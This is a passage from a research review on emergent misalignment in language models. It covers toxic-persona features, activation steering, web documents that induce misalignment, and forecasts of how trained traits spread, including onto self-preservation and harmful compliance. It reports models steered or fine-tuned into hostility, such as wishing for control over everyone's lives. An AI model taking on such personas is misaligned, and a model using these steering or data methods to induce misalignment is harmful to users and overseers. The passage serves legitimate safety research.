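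This audit also works in the second case, where the circularity distorts the result. People would find only 18 real examples among the 317 flagged hostile documents, and the corrected lift would be 1. The audit still assumes that the detector misses the same share of insecure code in hostile documents as elsewhere. To test that, we would need examples found without the detector, such as files with publicly reported vulnerabilities, much as Hojel and colleagues used their hand-picked websites. The hostility labels would need a similar audit.

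The people labelling documents would also have to agree on what counts as an example of each concept. The six people in the comparison agreed only moderately even about things such as format and education level, and they might well disagree more about whether code is malicious or merely careless. Researchers should have several people label the same documents and calculate the lift separately from each person's labels. If one person's labels give a lift of 3 and another's give 1, a larger corpus will not show which is right.

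## Which web documents carry the concepts that fine-tuning amplifies?

The searches described so far start with a trait, such as hostility, and look for it in a corpus. Researchers have also started with a model, finding the concepts that grow more active inside it when it becomes misaligned and then looking for the web documents that activate those concepts most. This method does not require anyone to guess which phrases express malice, but it still relies on a trained model to recognise concepts.

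### Model diffing and steering

Model diffing compares the internal activity of two versions of a model on the same prompts. Suppose we fine-tune one copy of a model on bad medical advice and another on good medical advice. We run both on questions that might bring out misalignment, and average the activity of each SAE feature over all the tokens. The change in feature *i* is

$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{align}}$$

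where the two *Z* terms are the averages for the misaligned and the aligned copy. Both copies have learned to talk about medicine, so features that rose for that reason should mostly cancel out. This removes much of the drift. The features with the largest positive differences are candidates for causing the misalignment.

A feature might also rise as a side effect of hostile answers. Researchers test this with activation steering, adding the feature's direction while the model writes:

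$$h' = h + \alpha d_i$$

Here *h* is the activity at one layer, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of the feature and *α* is the steering strength. If a positive *α* makes a harmless model hostile and a negative *α* makes a misaligned model harmless, the feature probably has a causal role. Strong steering also produces gibberish, so the two studies below report the best result with at most 10% incoherent answers.

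### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's base model on pretraining text. It then compared the original GPT-4o with nine versions fine-tuned on insecure code or obviously wrong advice. From the 1,000 features whose activation rose most after fine-tuning, it kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly when used for steering.

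The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. When offered a single wish, for example, the steered model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the feature reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI's plain-language summary of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtraction almost completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code but was less effective on a model trained to give bad legal information.

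To interpret the feature, the researchers looked for the passages in WebText, a collection of web pages used as a proxy corpus, that activated it most. These were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. In one passage, a German wartime pilot laughs about firing on a crowd in a market square. In another, a character in Harry Potter fan fiction plots to force Harry into marriage. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. This may reflect a real association in web text, because people who post such advice are often joking.

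The passages are less helpful for explaining insecure code. None of the three in OpenAI's summary is about programming. The strongest examples also show only what a feature responds to, not how often it is active near insecure code.

One side experiment comes closer to measuring an association between bad advice and the toxic persona. Fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable, so the researchers tested whether adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o would do the same. It did for every dataset of incorrect advice, and it made the answers less probable in almost every dataset of correct advice. This change in probability is much like the likelihood ratio in the latent-source model, and it explains why training on bad advice would strengthen the feature. But it is calculated from the model's own predictions, so we still don't know whether the model learned the association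 from documents that contain both bad advice and toxic characters.

The feature also became substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only once the incorrect share reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. A null model could therefore predict the feature's activity correctly and still get the misalignment rate wrong.

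### Does the concept exist before fine-tuning?

The toxic persona feature comes from an SAE trained on a base model, so GPT-4o must have represented something like it before the harmful fine-tuning. More direct evidence comes from open models with saved snapshots. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied 17 snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They had each snapshot write about a character who was either evil or harmless, then subtracted the average activity for the harmless character from the average for the evil one. This gave them a direction they could use for steering without an SAE.

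A working direction for "evil" could be extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early snapshots also made the finished assistant more evil. The direction kept changing after that, and the earliest versions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one, where 1 means identical. The main findings also held for Apertus, another open model.

This is good evidence for one premise of the web-text explanation, that models learn about malicious characters in pretraining, so fine-tuning does not have to create the concept. The other premise, that web text links malicious characters with insecure code, needs separate evidence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues do not establish which documents give rise to these directions.

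### One million web documents

Vetter and colleagues tried to find the web documents that carry the concepts fine-tuning amplifies. They fine-tuned four open assistant models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and compared each with a copy trained on good answers in the same domain. They measured misalignment on the eight selected questions from the insecure-code experiment, sampling 30 answers to each. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. No model trained on good answers gave more than one misaligned answer out of 240.

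Among the 200 features that rose most in each domain, the majority had nothing obvious to do with alignment. The researchers therefore read descriptions of the features and chose about 30 per model that seemed relevant, such as jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), sarcasm and manipulation. About 20% of these caused misalignment when used for steering. The best feature for each model compares with fine-tuning as follows:

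| Model | Misalignment rate after harmful fine-tuning | Highest rate from steering one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 62% |

The 62% comes from a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature, which resembles OpenAI's toxic persona and is active on requests for the assistant to become evil or uncensored. In Qwen, the best single feature had less effect than fine-tuning in any of the three domains, so the misalignment there probably depends on several features.

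To test whether steering causes misalignment regardless of the feature, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same lists. The highest misalignment rate for a random feature averaged 0.2% or less in each model, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the features they had picked, so the meaning of a feature matters. How much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict its effect in steering, which is a reason for caution about rankings based only on the rise.

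The researchers used one million documents from the web portion of Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining data, as a proxy corpus. They ran the documents through the models and, for each of 23 features that had caused misalignment, ranked the documents by that feature's average activity.

The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories about domination, and first-person accounts of abuse. Many were blogs, political opinion posts or fan pages. Features for sarcasm responded to a mocking tone across many subjects, and features for jailbreaks responded to documents about exploiting restrictions. The documents about exploiting restrictions are the closest to hacking, but the main themes are villains and cruelty, and there is no sign that the concepts appear mainly on hacker forums.

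The sample contains equal numbers of documents from 24 topics, so we cannot use it to estimate how common the concepts are on the web. Within the sample, the share of text on which a feature was active was not clearly related to how much misalignment the feature caused (a correlation of 0.17 across the 23 features). With so few features, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

### Training on the retrieved documents

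If these documents carry the relevant concepts, fine-tuning on them might make a model misaligned. Vetter and colleagues first trained each model on the 1,000 top documents for each feature, placing every document after the prompt "Tell me about this". The targeted feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the models' answers often looked like fragments of web pages.

For a fairer test, the researchers took the top 50,000 documents for each of three features and selected the 1,000 that scored highest for quality and harmful content. A language model wrote a matching user prompt for each document. GPT-4o mini then prepared two versions of the answers. In one, it removed web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. In the other, it used the document only as inspiration for a new prompt and answer. The researchers also repeated both procedures with random documents. These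 are the results for the two Gemma models with 1,000 examples and the highest learning rate (the size of each training adjustment):

| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2, misaligned | Gemma 2, incoherent | Gemma 3, misaligned | Gemma 3, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents, cleaned | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Random documents, cleaned | 3.8% | 66.3% | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| New pairs based on retrieved documents | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
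| New pairs based on random documents | 3.8% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment in any of the three models tested. Lower learning rates kept the answers more coherent but produced even less misalignment. The generated pairs produced more coherent misalignment, even across models. Gemma 2 reached 10.8% at a lower learning rate when trained on pairs based on the documents for Gemma 3's feature. These rates are well below the 17 to 35% from the original harmful advice, perhaps partly because there were fewer examples.

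The failure of the human-written documents is less conclusive than it looks, because an incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned. After training on the cleaned documents, only about 27% of Gemma 2's answers were coherent, and 8.6% of those were misaligned. The corresponding figure was 7.5% for the generated pairs and 11% for random documents. Since random documents gave the highest rate, these figures don't show that the retrieved documents caused the hostility. The training damaged the model too much for a clean comparison. In Gemma 3, the retrieved documents did produce more misalignment than random ones at a similar level of incoherence, although the numbers of misaligned answers were small.

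Vetter and colleagues conclude that the retrieved content accounts for most of the misalignment caused by the generated pairs. The table supports this for Gemma 3, where pairs based on random documents gave about 38% of the full rate, but not for Gemma 2, where they gave 60%. Across both models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with retrieved content as with random content (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). The researchers warn that this interval treats answers from the same model to the same eight questions as independent. The retrieved content probably contributes, but so does something about turning documents into generated answers.

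### What the result means for the null model

The training documents in this experiment were full of villains and cruelty, so it did not need a link from code to hostility, as the insecure-code experiment did. A null model that treats every document about malice as evidence for a malicious assistant does poorly here. It should easily predict a malicious assistant from these documents, but it would also predict about the same effect from the cleaned documents and the generated pairs, because they covered the same content.

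The latent-source model gives a better answer by treating a document as evidence about its author. Fans usually write the fan pages about villains, so training on these pages is evidence that the next text should be a fan page, but it is little evidence of how an assistant would answer a bored user. A survivor's account of abuse is even weaker evidence of a cruel author. The retrieval method ranks documents by how active a concept is, so it cannot distinguish a malicious speaker from someone writing about malice.

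On this view, the generated pairs work because they express the concept in the assistant's own voice. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning connects a persona learned in pretraining to the assistant's role. This would let us keep the idea that models learn personas from web text, but it makes the corpus statistic harder to calculate, because few web documents contain a helper who quietly sabotages a novice's code.

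### Are documents and chat answers different training signals?

A defender of the web-text explanation could say that the human-written documents failed only because assistant models expect a question and an answer. There is good evidence that format matters. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average when Li and colleagues recast bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice. In one case, an assistant's statement that it liked "out-of-tune recorder solos" became a function that returned the same sentence. But the recasting did not always preserve the content. In one example of insecure code recast as advice, the assistant also argues that fixing the flaw would be "unnecessary fussiness", which the original code did not do.

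Format is unlikely to be the whole reason, though, because human-written text also fails to cause much misalignment when it comes as questions and answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong mathematics solutions by people, a filtered set of bad questions and answers, and 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code repositories, for which GPT-4o later wrote prompts. It excluded models with too many incoherent answers, and misalignment in the rest was below 1% for every dataset. The toxic persona feature was barely active, and the faulty datasets were only slightly and inconsistently worse than the good ones.

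The vulnerable functions are the most relevant to the original surprise, because they are real insecure code of the sort people publish online. Training on them apparently did not bring out hatred, which suggests that insecure code on the web is not strong evidence of a hateful author. One likely reason is that most real vulnerabilities are honest mistakes, unlike the flaws in the synthetic examples. If so, even if we found a high lift between ordinary insecure code and hostile talk, it would be a poor explanation of emergent misalignment.

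This evidence has the same weakness as the results from web documents. GPT-4o became incoherent after only 5 to 10 training steps on human-written data, so the models that were still coherent had received very little training. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning on text unlike a model's own answers causes this incoherence. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote some of the human answers, both incoherence and misalignment fell. Model-like phrasing therefore does not cause misalignment by itself, but it may allow a model to learn from harmful content without becoming incoherent. A good test, which Vetter and colleagues leave to future work, would use malicious answers that people wrote for a chat assistant.

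### Tracing misalignment to fine-tuning examples

Other researchers have used influence functions to find which fine-tuning examples matter most. These functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. They are usually used to trace one particular answer, so they tend to pick out examples that share its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead traces the activity of a concept direction, such as "evil", back to training examples.

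For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, the ordinary method highlighted features for legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence highlighted slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The researchers then ranked the examples in four datasets, each half harmful and half harmless, and retrained models on subsets of them. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the "evil" score. In the insecure-code dataset, training on only the highest-ranked examples produced a score about ten times as high as training on the full dataset.

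They also tested a shortcut, about 20 times faster, that scores each example by how strongly it activates the concept. Vetter and colleagues ranked web documents in a similar way. The shortcut worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were mistakes in school mathematics. Training on wrong sums can evidently make a model more malicious, even though the sums don't look malicious. The same may be true of pretraining documents, so a search for the text that most activates "evil" could miss documents that link carelessness or sabotage with malice.

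Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples often differ between models. The rank correlation between different models' influence scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for bad car advice, and was sometimes negative for career and education advice. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only part of the difference. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but choosing examples by those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. The researchers did not find a convincing explanation for why some examples are more influential.

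This is a problem for any null model that assigns each example a single number from a shared web corpus, because such a null model would predict the same ranking of examples for every model. The null model could still hold for whole datasets, since all the models became misaligned after fine-tuning on the same data.

Both studies estimate how fine-tuning examples affect a model, without searching the pretraining text or counting co-occurrences. An example could have a large influence because web text links it with malice or because of how a particular model represents it, and the score would be the same in either case. Even if we applied these methods to pretraining documents, they would estimate how much each document affected the model rather than how often two traits appear together.

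## Can the spread of a trait be predicted before fine-tuning?

If the spread of a trait follows from associations in web text, someone who knows those associations should be able to predict the spread before fine-tuning. Several groups scored similar forecasts in 2026. None used a table of how often traits appear together in a corpus, but their results show how well such a table would have to perform.

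### Twenty-four traits, trained one at a time

Hunter and colleagues studied 24 traits, including narcissism, honesty, risk-taking and claiming to be sentient. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the larger model Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They brought out the traits in four ways: a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation), eight example answers in the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score highly on the trait. They applied all four only to Qwen3.5-9B.

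Another language model acted as judge and scored each answer from 0 to 100. Differences near the ends of such a scale tend to look too small, so the researchers converted each score *s* to log-odds:

$$\ell(s)=\log\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad q=\frac{s+0.5}{101}$$

The spillover from trait A to trait B is then

$$S(A\to B)=\frac{\bar\ell_B(\text{model trained on }A)-\bar\ell_B(\text{original model})}{\sigma_B}$$

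where the bars are averages over the test questions for B, and *σ<sub>B</sub>* is the standard deviation of the log-odds for that trait. If every answer went from a score of 50 to 73, for example, the log-odds would rise from 0 to about 1. With a standard deviation of 2, the spillover would be 0.5. Spillover onto other traits was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the trained trait itself.

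Hunter and colleagues then tested several ways of forecasting the spillover from ordinary fine-tuning:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with observed spillover | Fine-tuning it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 | Same trait, other models |
| Drift | 0.58 | Other traits, same model |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best instructions | about 0.35 | None |
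| Training on "nothing in particular" | 0.34 | Neutral data, same model |
| Correlations between human traits | 0.32 | None |
| The model's forecast of its own change | 0.24 | None |

The 0.71 means that spillover is far from random and that most of the pattern to be predicted is common to the three models. The models may agree because they learned the same associations from similar web text. But they were also fine-tuned on the same answers, and any natural answer demonstrates several traits at once. In a side experiment on an earlier version of the setup, a Llama model trained on another model's ordinary answers moved towards that model's traits, with correlations of 0.90, 0.71 and 0.38 for three sources of answers. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the fine-tuning answers and not from pretraining.

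The system prompt result is more useful to someone who wants a forecast. Telling a model to be narcissistic and measuring what else changes tells us a good deal about what fine-tuning on narcissism will do. This fits the idea that fine-tuning selects a character the model can already play. Example answers in the prompt also predicted fine-tuning spillover well in the base model (0.67), but not in the assistant version (0.16), possibly because the examples were weaker there. They failed to bring out six of the 24 traits in the assistant version, compared with two in the base model.

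### Why drift is the baseline

Hunter and colleagues used drift to forecast how training trait A would affect trait B, by averaging the effects on B of training every other trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuning run made the model claim sentience more (+0.72), comply with more harmful requests (+0.56) and show less care for the user (−0.99).

This forecast reaches 0.58 without any information about how A and B are related. If common traits drift more than rare ones, a table of corpus associations could correlate quite well with spillover just by reflecting how common each trait is. The null model is about pairs of traits, so it has to predict what remains after we subtract the drift. Suppose drift lowers care for the user by 1.0 on average, but training on risk-taking lowers it by 1.3 and training on honesty by only 0.7. The association table has to predict that the drop is 0.3 larger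 than average for risk-taking and 0.3 smaller for honesty.

The forecasts from Claude and from human traits do worse than drift, but they may still add to it. Drift uses the results of many fine-tuning runs on the same model, while the other two use none. Hunter and colleagues scored each forecast on its own, so we can't tell how much of the remaining, pair-specific spillover any of them would predict.

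The "nothing in particular" training gives another baseline. In Qwen3.5-9B, it moved traits about half as much as typical spillover did. Across the three models, its effects correlated with drift at 0.46, so the two baselines overlap only partly.

Much of the drift in Qwen3.5-9B seems to be assistant training wearing off. Traits drifted towards their levels in the base version, with a correlation of 0.88, or 0.72 after controlling for each trait's starting level. But drift alone poorly explains the original insecure-code result, because the same training on secure code caused almost no misalignment.

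Nadaf found a similar shared effect in the first step of fine-tuning. He calculated how much that step would raise the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The result predicted how the probabilities had changed as many as 375 steps later, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But it mostly predicted which questions would be affected regardless of the training data. A first step on harmless conversations pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than one on insecure code. Presenting the same code as insecure instead of educational made a consistent difference of only about 7%.

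### Human personality as an association table

Narcissistic people tend to seek power, and psychologists have measured many such correlations. To turn these into forecasts, Hunter and colleagues matched the traits they were studying to human ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 used the published correlations to fill in a complete table of trait pairs. The forecast is that training a model on one trait will raise another in proportion to how strongly the two correlate in people.

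This forecast is the closest in the study to a co-occurrence table. Each pair of traits gets one number, which is roughly the same in both directions and needs no information about the model's internal activity. The correlations describe people, who are also the natural unit for the persona selection model. However, they come from questionnaires rather than web text, and a language model filled in the table, so that model's own associations may have influenced the result.

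The forecast from human personality correlated with observed spillover at 0.32 overall and 0.41 for the 58 cases with the strongest human evidence. Hunter and colleagues describe the 0.32 as roughly half the predictable signal, since the models' spillovers correlate with each other at 0.69 on average. This slightly overstates the forecast's success, because the 0.69 is lowered by noise in both models being compared. If the models share one underlying table of spillovers and differ only by independent noise, a perfect forecast would correlate with each model at the square root of 0.69, or 0.83. The overall correlation of 0.32 is a little under two-fifths of that.

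Some of its mistakes would be hard for any simple association table to avoid. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable, but training on cooperation lowered the models' agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each, and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. Perhaps a cooperative assistant is one that does what it is told. A count of how often web pages mention cooperation alongside kindness would probably have led to the same wrong forecast, that the models would become kinder.

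Other errors arise because the effect between two traits can depend on which one is trained. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly the predicted 0.60. Training on narcissism was predicted to lower honesty and humility by the same amount, but the drop was only 0.08.

The forecasts were also poor for traits without a clear human counterpart. For spillover onto self-preservation, the correlation was −0.14, compared with 0.49 to 0.71 for narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence. Corpus counts might predict this spillover better than questionnaires do, since web text contains plenty of fiction about machines that resist being switched off.

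Claude also made forecasts under other instructions, one of which was to assume that fine-tuning moves the assistant along a few persona directions learned in pretraining. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35. No theory clearly beat Claude's own judgment, though persona theory may still be right about the general direction.

### Names, behaviour and whole datasets

The forecast depends heavily on how researchers represent a trait. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, and measured the effect on all 66. They tested whether training on one value had more effect on values with a similar representation.

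Similarity between written descriptions of the values predicted almost nothing, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The same text-embedding method worked substantially better on example answers that followed or violated each value. The best methods used the model's internal activity on such answers and reached 0.45. One of them finds a direction for each value, much like the method described earlier for "evil".

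This is a warning for anyone who plans to build a co-occurrence table by searching for trait names. How similar two traits' descriptions are is different from how often the traits appear together, but both depend on how people talk about a value, whereas fine-tuning examples show the value in use. Counting examples of behaviour would probably predict spread better, though it would be much harder to do. The study's main comparison has no drift baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.45 is specific to particular pairs.

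The study also provides evidence on whether a symmetric measure such as lift can work. Liu and colleagues replaced each pair's two spillovers with a single symmetric value, and the result correlated at 0.89 with the original table. If that value is the average of the two spillovers, 0.89 implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the two directions. Even if the directions were unrelated, the averages would correlate at about 0.71 with the original table, because each spillover makes up half of its own average. Hunter and colleagues found a correlation between directions of only 0.18 for ordinary fine-tuning but 0.56 for reinforcement learning, so symmetry seems to depend on the traits and the training method.

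*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase one kind of misbehaviour. To account for drift, the increase must also be larger than the one harmless fine-tuning causes.

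They scored forecasters partly by AUROC, which is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the misbehaviour increased than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Leading language models that saw 100 of the training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A better forecaster reached 0.80 on stronger models and datasets it had not seen before. It used a simple regression on four numbers:

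- how often that misbehaviour had increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how often the target model already chose misaligned answers
- a language model's rating of how consistently the dataset pushes towards that misbehaviour
- the highest such rating for any of the 16 kinds

The regression's average squared error was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were positive, so always predicting 22% would give an error of about 0.17. The improvement is therefore real but moderate. The regression relied almost entirely on the last of the two ratings, the highest one. It mainly identified datasets that do broad harm and captured little about which misbehaviours occur together, whereas a null model based on lift is supposed to do the opposite. Chen and colleagues also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in open conversation.

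### Forecasting which questions draw harmful answers

For a given fine-tuning dataset, we can also try to predict which test questions will bring out the harm. As mentioned at the start, Li and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.73 between later harmfulness and distance from the fine-tuning data. They took each prompt's activity *h* in the original model, usually at its last token, and calculated

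$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big)$$

where *μ* is the average activity for the fine-tuning prompts. The test set was 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Apart from choosing the layer, this forecast involves no fitting to the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

Averaging over groups of prompts inflates the −0.73 correlation because it cancels most of the variation that distance doesn't explain. If the relationship is roughly linear and the rest is independent noise, a correlation of −0.23 across single prompts would become −0.73 in groups of 20. Choosing the best layer probably inflates the correlation less, since many other layers showed the same pattern. The judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.60 on 200 answers, so they are adequate for comparing groups but noisy for individual answers.

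Distance may partly be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. The test prompts closest to the medical, financial and sports advice datasets were usually the most open-ended, and an open-ended prompt leaves more room for a harmful answer. For insecure code, there was no strong link between distance and open-endedness, so that result is more convincing.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting a model to be evil. Four models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average correlation of −0.75 on 2,000 unfiltered prompts. With an evil system prompt, the original models' answers were more harmful overall, but the average correlation was only −0.08. With eight evil examples in the prompt, the average was +0.43. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona.

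The contrast holds for every model except Olmo, one of the four, where the evil prompt gave −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning. Still, the result is a problem for the simplest latent-source model, in which a single malicious character answers every question. A character whose malice depends on the situation would fit the result better, but then the null model would need a separate association for each situation instead of one number for hostility.

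Recasting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved misalignment, which supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues also looked for the direction in each model's activity that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. In an Olmo model, the directions after medical and financial training were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those after medical training and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. If these are different kinds of misalignment, they may have different associations in the corpus, and one count of hostile text could not represent both.

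Some of the variation seems impossible to predict from any corpus statistic. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of a question sometimes changed the average harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points out of 100, and distance did not predict these changes.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted a fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores on individual questions from the activity each question produced before fine-tuning. They measured how strongly that activity pointed in each of 150 random directions and fitted a regression from these measurements to the scores. On held-out questions, the regression explained about 20 to 50% of the variance, with a range of 22 to 38% for insecure code.

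These figures avoid the grouping problem, but they are not quite forecasts, because the regression needs the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. It may also have learned which questions are requests for something harmful. More interestingly, activity from the base model worked about as well as activity from the assistant version, so much of the useful information must have been present before assistant training.

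The base model's answers were less informative. On the two larger question sets, their harmlessness scores correlated at only about 0.3 with those of the fine-tuned models. A simple return to the base model does not explain the scores of one Qwen model trained on insecure code. When asked for its wish, it scored 78 out of 100 for harmlessness, below both the base model (90) and the assistant (100). On a question from a user who has had enough of her husband, the fine-tuned model scored 94 and the base model 68.

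Zhang and colleagues also found that the more a test question's activity overlapped with that of the training questions, the more similarly they changed during fine-tuning. By their account, *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) compared training data with a direction for harmfulness and found a shared geometry that pushes answers towards harm. Both results help explain how training on one thing can affect another, but the overlaps are properties of a trained model and could come from co-occurrence in the corpus or from something else.

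One of their datasets is a partial exception to the poor results with human-written text. Training on the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site caused broad misalignment. Training on the most upvoted answers also did, but less. Their measure of alignment also falls when the model's answers become incoherent, so both datasets may have done some general damage to the model. An association would therefore have to explain only why the downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the upvoted ones.

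### New facts built on old ones

For facts, there is clearer evidence that what a model learned in pretraining affects how fine-tuning spreads. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, started with relations that models had learned in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in. They gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned models on the labels for some places, without stating the rule, and tested them on other places. A model fine-tuned to label Paris "crab" can get Munich right only by using what it learned about continents in pretraining.

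Before fine-tuning, a simple linear classifier was used to read the original answer from the model's activity at the subject's name. Its accuracy predicted how well the new labels would spread to other subjects, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across 70 relations in each of 11 models. The model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. A model can evidently recall a fact without representing it in a way that helps it learn related things.

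Mehri and Schütze also used infini-gram to count how often the subjects appear in Dolma, an open corpus. Controlling for these counts reduced the correlations only slightly, to between 0.85 and 0.91. The counts are marginal frequencies, which cover the subjects alone, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of co-occurrence. Merullo and colleagues had found that how often a subject and its answer appear together predicts a related kind of linearity better than marginal counts do, with a correlation of 0.82.

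Joint counts may therefore predict the spread of new facts indirectly. If the correlations of 0.82 and about 0.9 both held for the same relations and the same measure of linearity, joint counts would have to correlate with generalisation at about 0.49 or higher. This bound is only a rough guide because the two studies used different relations and measures. Facts about continents are also very different from traits such as malice, so the result may not carry over. Still, the findings suggest a plausible mechanism for the null model, in which frequent joint appearances shape the language model's representations, and those representations determine what fine-tuning spreads to.

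### What else shapes a model's activity?

A forecast based on a model's internal activity can succeed even if corpus counts would fail, because that activity depends on all of the model's training so far. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that assistant training changes how strongly the persona directions from pretraining are expressed. Most of the suppression of these directions happened at the stage where the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

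Earlier rounds of fine-tuning also affect how far a trait spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments that trained a model on one dataset, then on a second with a particular prefix in the prompt. The first round made the effects of the second spread more widely to prompts without that prefix, even when the two rounds taught different behaviours. The pretraining corpus was the same with or without the first round, so counts from it could not have predicted the difference.

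There is less evidence that architecture matters much. The similarities between values that Liu and colleagues measured were much the same in Olmo and Qwen models, with an average correlation of 0.84 across their models and training methods. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, included Falcon Mamba, which has a different design from the other four models they tested. They trained models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured how often they did so on that subject and on others. The two rates approximately followed

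$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where *Φ*<sup>−1</sup> converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If *α* is −1 and *β* is 0.5, for example, raising the rate on the trained subject from 50% to 84% raises the other rate from about 16% to 31%.

For each pair of subjects, one line roughly fitted all five models. Lines fitted to four of them explained a median of 67% of the variance in the fifth for unsafe answers and 94% for flattery. There were exceptions, such as an Olmo model whose unsafe answers spread much less from extreme sports to medicine. The forecast also needs the rate on the trained subject, which is only available after fine-tuning. But the lines depend mainly on the pair of subjects rather than the model, so it would be sensible to try to predict *α* and *β* from a corpus.

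Even these lines depend on how we train the model. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three layers of a Qwen model, *β* for unsafe answers fell in all ten pairs of subjects, by a median of 0.28. Changing the usual settings that limit how much a model learns had a much smaller effect. For flattery, training early or late layers made almost no difference. The same pretraining text and examples can therefore produce different amounts of transfer, so a forecast from corpus counts has to specify the training method as well as the traits.

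## Which fine-tuning results fit web associations, and which do not?

Many narrow datasets besides insecure code have changed a model broadly, including number sequences, outdated bird names and opinions about music. A link in web text is easy to find once we know the result, so a case supports the association hypothesis much more strongly if someone identified the link before training, using text rather than the behaviour of other fine-tuned models. None of the experiments below began with a corpus count, so we have to judge what a count would probably have shown.

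### The same code for a different reason

Besides the secure-code control, Betley and colleagues used two other relevant controls. In one, they fine-tuned models to stop refusing harmful requests. If a crude association account were right, this should cause at least as much hostility as training on insecure code, because helping criminals is surely closer to malice than setting file permissions carelessly. These models complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment.

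The other control is the class version described earlier, where the user requests the same vulnerable code for teaching and most of the misalignment disappears. This does not fit a simple count of topics, but it does fit a latent-source model, since a helpful teacher might well write such code on request. However, Betley and colleagues say the controls led them to hypothesise that the assistant's apparent intent matters, so they did not predict this in advance.

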